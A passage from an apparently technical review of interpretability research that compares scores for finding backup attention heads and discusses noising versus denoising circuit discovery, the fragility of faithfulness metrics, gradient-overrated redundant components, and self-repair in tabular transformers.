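| Signed growth (CoAx) | 6.70 | 3.55 |
| AtP* | 6.86 | 3.76 |
| Plain attribution patching | 6.59 | 3.43 |
| Single ablation in the intact model | 4.20 | 4.41 |
| Next-strongest induction heads | 3.75 | 3.77 |
| Co-activation | 2.63 | 2.86 |

Averaged over all eight models, AtP* has a slightly higher gain than the other scores, but if Qwen is excluded, the ordinary ablation score has the highest average. Signed growth has the highest gain on four of the eight models, though its lead is 0.1 or less on two of them.

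This is weaker evidence against CoAx than it looks, because induction is a poor task for finding dormant backups. The earlier version of the preprint notes that induction heads share the work in the intact model, so scores computed on that model can already find them. The gain also measures total damage, a criterion that Gong and colleagues reject for the indirect-object knockout because it favours removing heads with other functions. The results show that signed growth finds heads that matter for induction in many models, but not that those heads are backups.

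### Redundancy in independent studies

Chen and colleagues describe the same blind spot using logic gates. In an OR gate, either of two inputs alone can activate the component that receives them. The usual search for a circuit starts from the intact model and corrupts one connection at a time, which they call noising. Corrupting one input of an OR gate changes nothing while the other works, so the search discards at least one of them. Denoising does the reverse, starting from a run on corrupted text and restoring one connection at a time. Restoring either input activates the OR gate, so the search finds both. But denoising can miss the inputs to an AND gate, because the gate needs all of them at once and restoring only one does not activate it.

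They therefore combine the two procedures. A connection that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, one that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, and one that both find contributes additively. The circuits must be about equal in size, because otherwise an additive connection can be misclassified. Unlike CoAx, the method needs no primary set, but it also doesn't test what takes over when a particular set is removed.

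Chen and colleagues tested the combination with three circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task and two others. Removing the circuits it found harmed the model more, as measured by both KL and accuracy, than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. Repeated searches with the combination also produced more similar circuits. On the indirect-object task, pairs of 5,000-edge circuits from one of the methods differed by about 510 more edges when the search used noising alone. In their diagrams of the circuit, OR gates almost always join heads with the same function, as one would expect if the heads back each other up.

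Yet the two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's output about equally well on their own. Faithfulness, as this is called, is the usual test of a circuit, and a circuit can't fail it for lacking a backup as long as the primaries are there. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones.

Their method varies the output reference. The noising half of the objective measures distance from the model's output on the original text, and the denoising half from its output on the corrupted text. But the starting state changes along with the reference, so the experiments can't show how much either change matters by itself.

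Faithfulness scores are also fragile for reasons unrelated to backups. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in an ablation experiment, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices. The indirect-object circuit, for instance, consists of specific connections, but its discoverers evaluated it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues found that such differences often change the scores substantially. An incompleteness score has the same problem because it also depends on ablating everything outside the circuit.

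Miller and colleagues argue that the output metric matters too, but they keep the metric that each circuit's discoverers used. For the indirect-object circuit, this is the percentage of the full model's answer margin that the circuit recovers. Because they don't vary the output reference, their evidence of fragility concerns only how researchers ablate.

Gradient scores can also make the opposite error and overrate redundant components. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) studies models that reverse or sort sequences, and calls these overrated components "Gradient Bloats". In the sorting models, ablating one of them changed accuracy by 3.1% on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8%. These components had high gradient scores because they were active, even though no single one was necessary. In the switch network, by contrast, the backup's gradient was zero.

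The joint drop is 14 times the average drop for one component, which is 3.1%. The study describes this as 14 times what the individual results predict, but an additive prediction would multiply 3.1% by the number of components removed, which would make the excess smaller. The study measures accuracy against the correct answer, so it doesn't vary the output reference either.

Outside language models, *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports self-repair in tabular foundation models, which are transformers that predict missing labels in a table from labelled examples. The researchers skipped one layer at a time and used a separately trained decoder to read off a prediction after each later layer. Performance generally recovered in the later layers, except when they skipped the first layer.

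Recovery alone doesn't show that later layers repair the damage. Suppose that two layers each add enough information to classify a row correctly. After the first is skipped, performance drops and then recovers at the second, even if the second does exactly what it would have done anyway. The researchers recognise that good performance at the final layer can't distinguish this redundancy from repair, but reading predictions at intermediate layers doesn't fully solve the problem. Freezing the later layers at their intact outputs could. If performance still recovered, the information was already there, whereas a failure to recover would point to repair. The study measures predictive performance instead of a distance between output distributions, so changing the output reference wouldn't affect its result.
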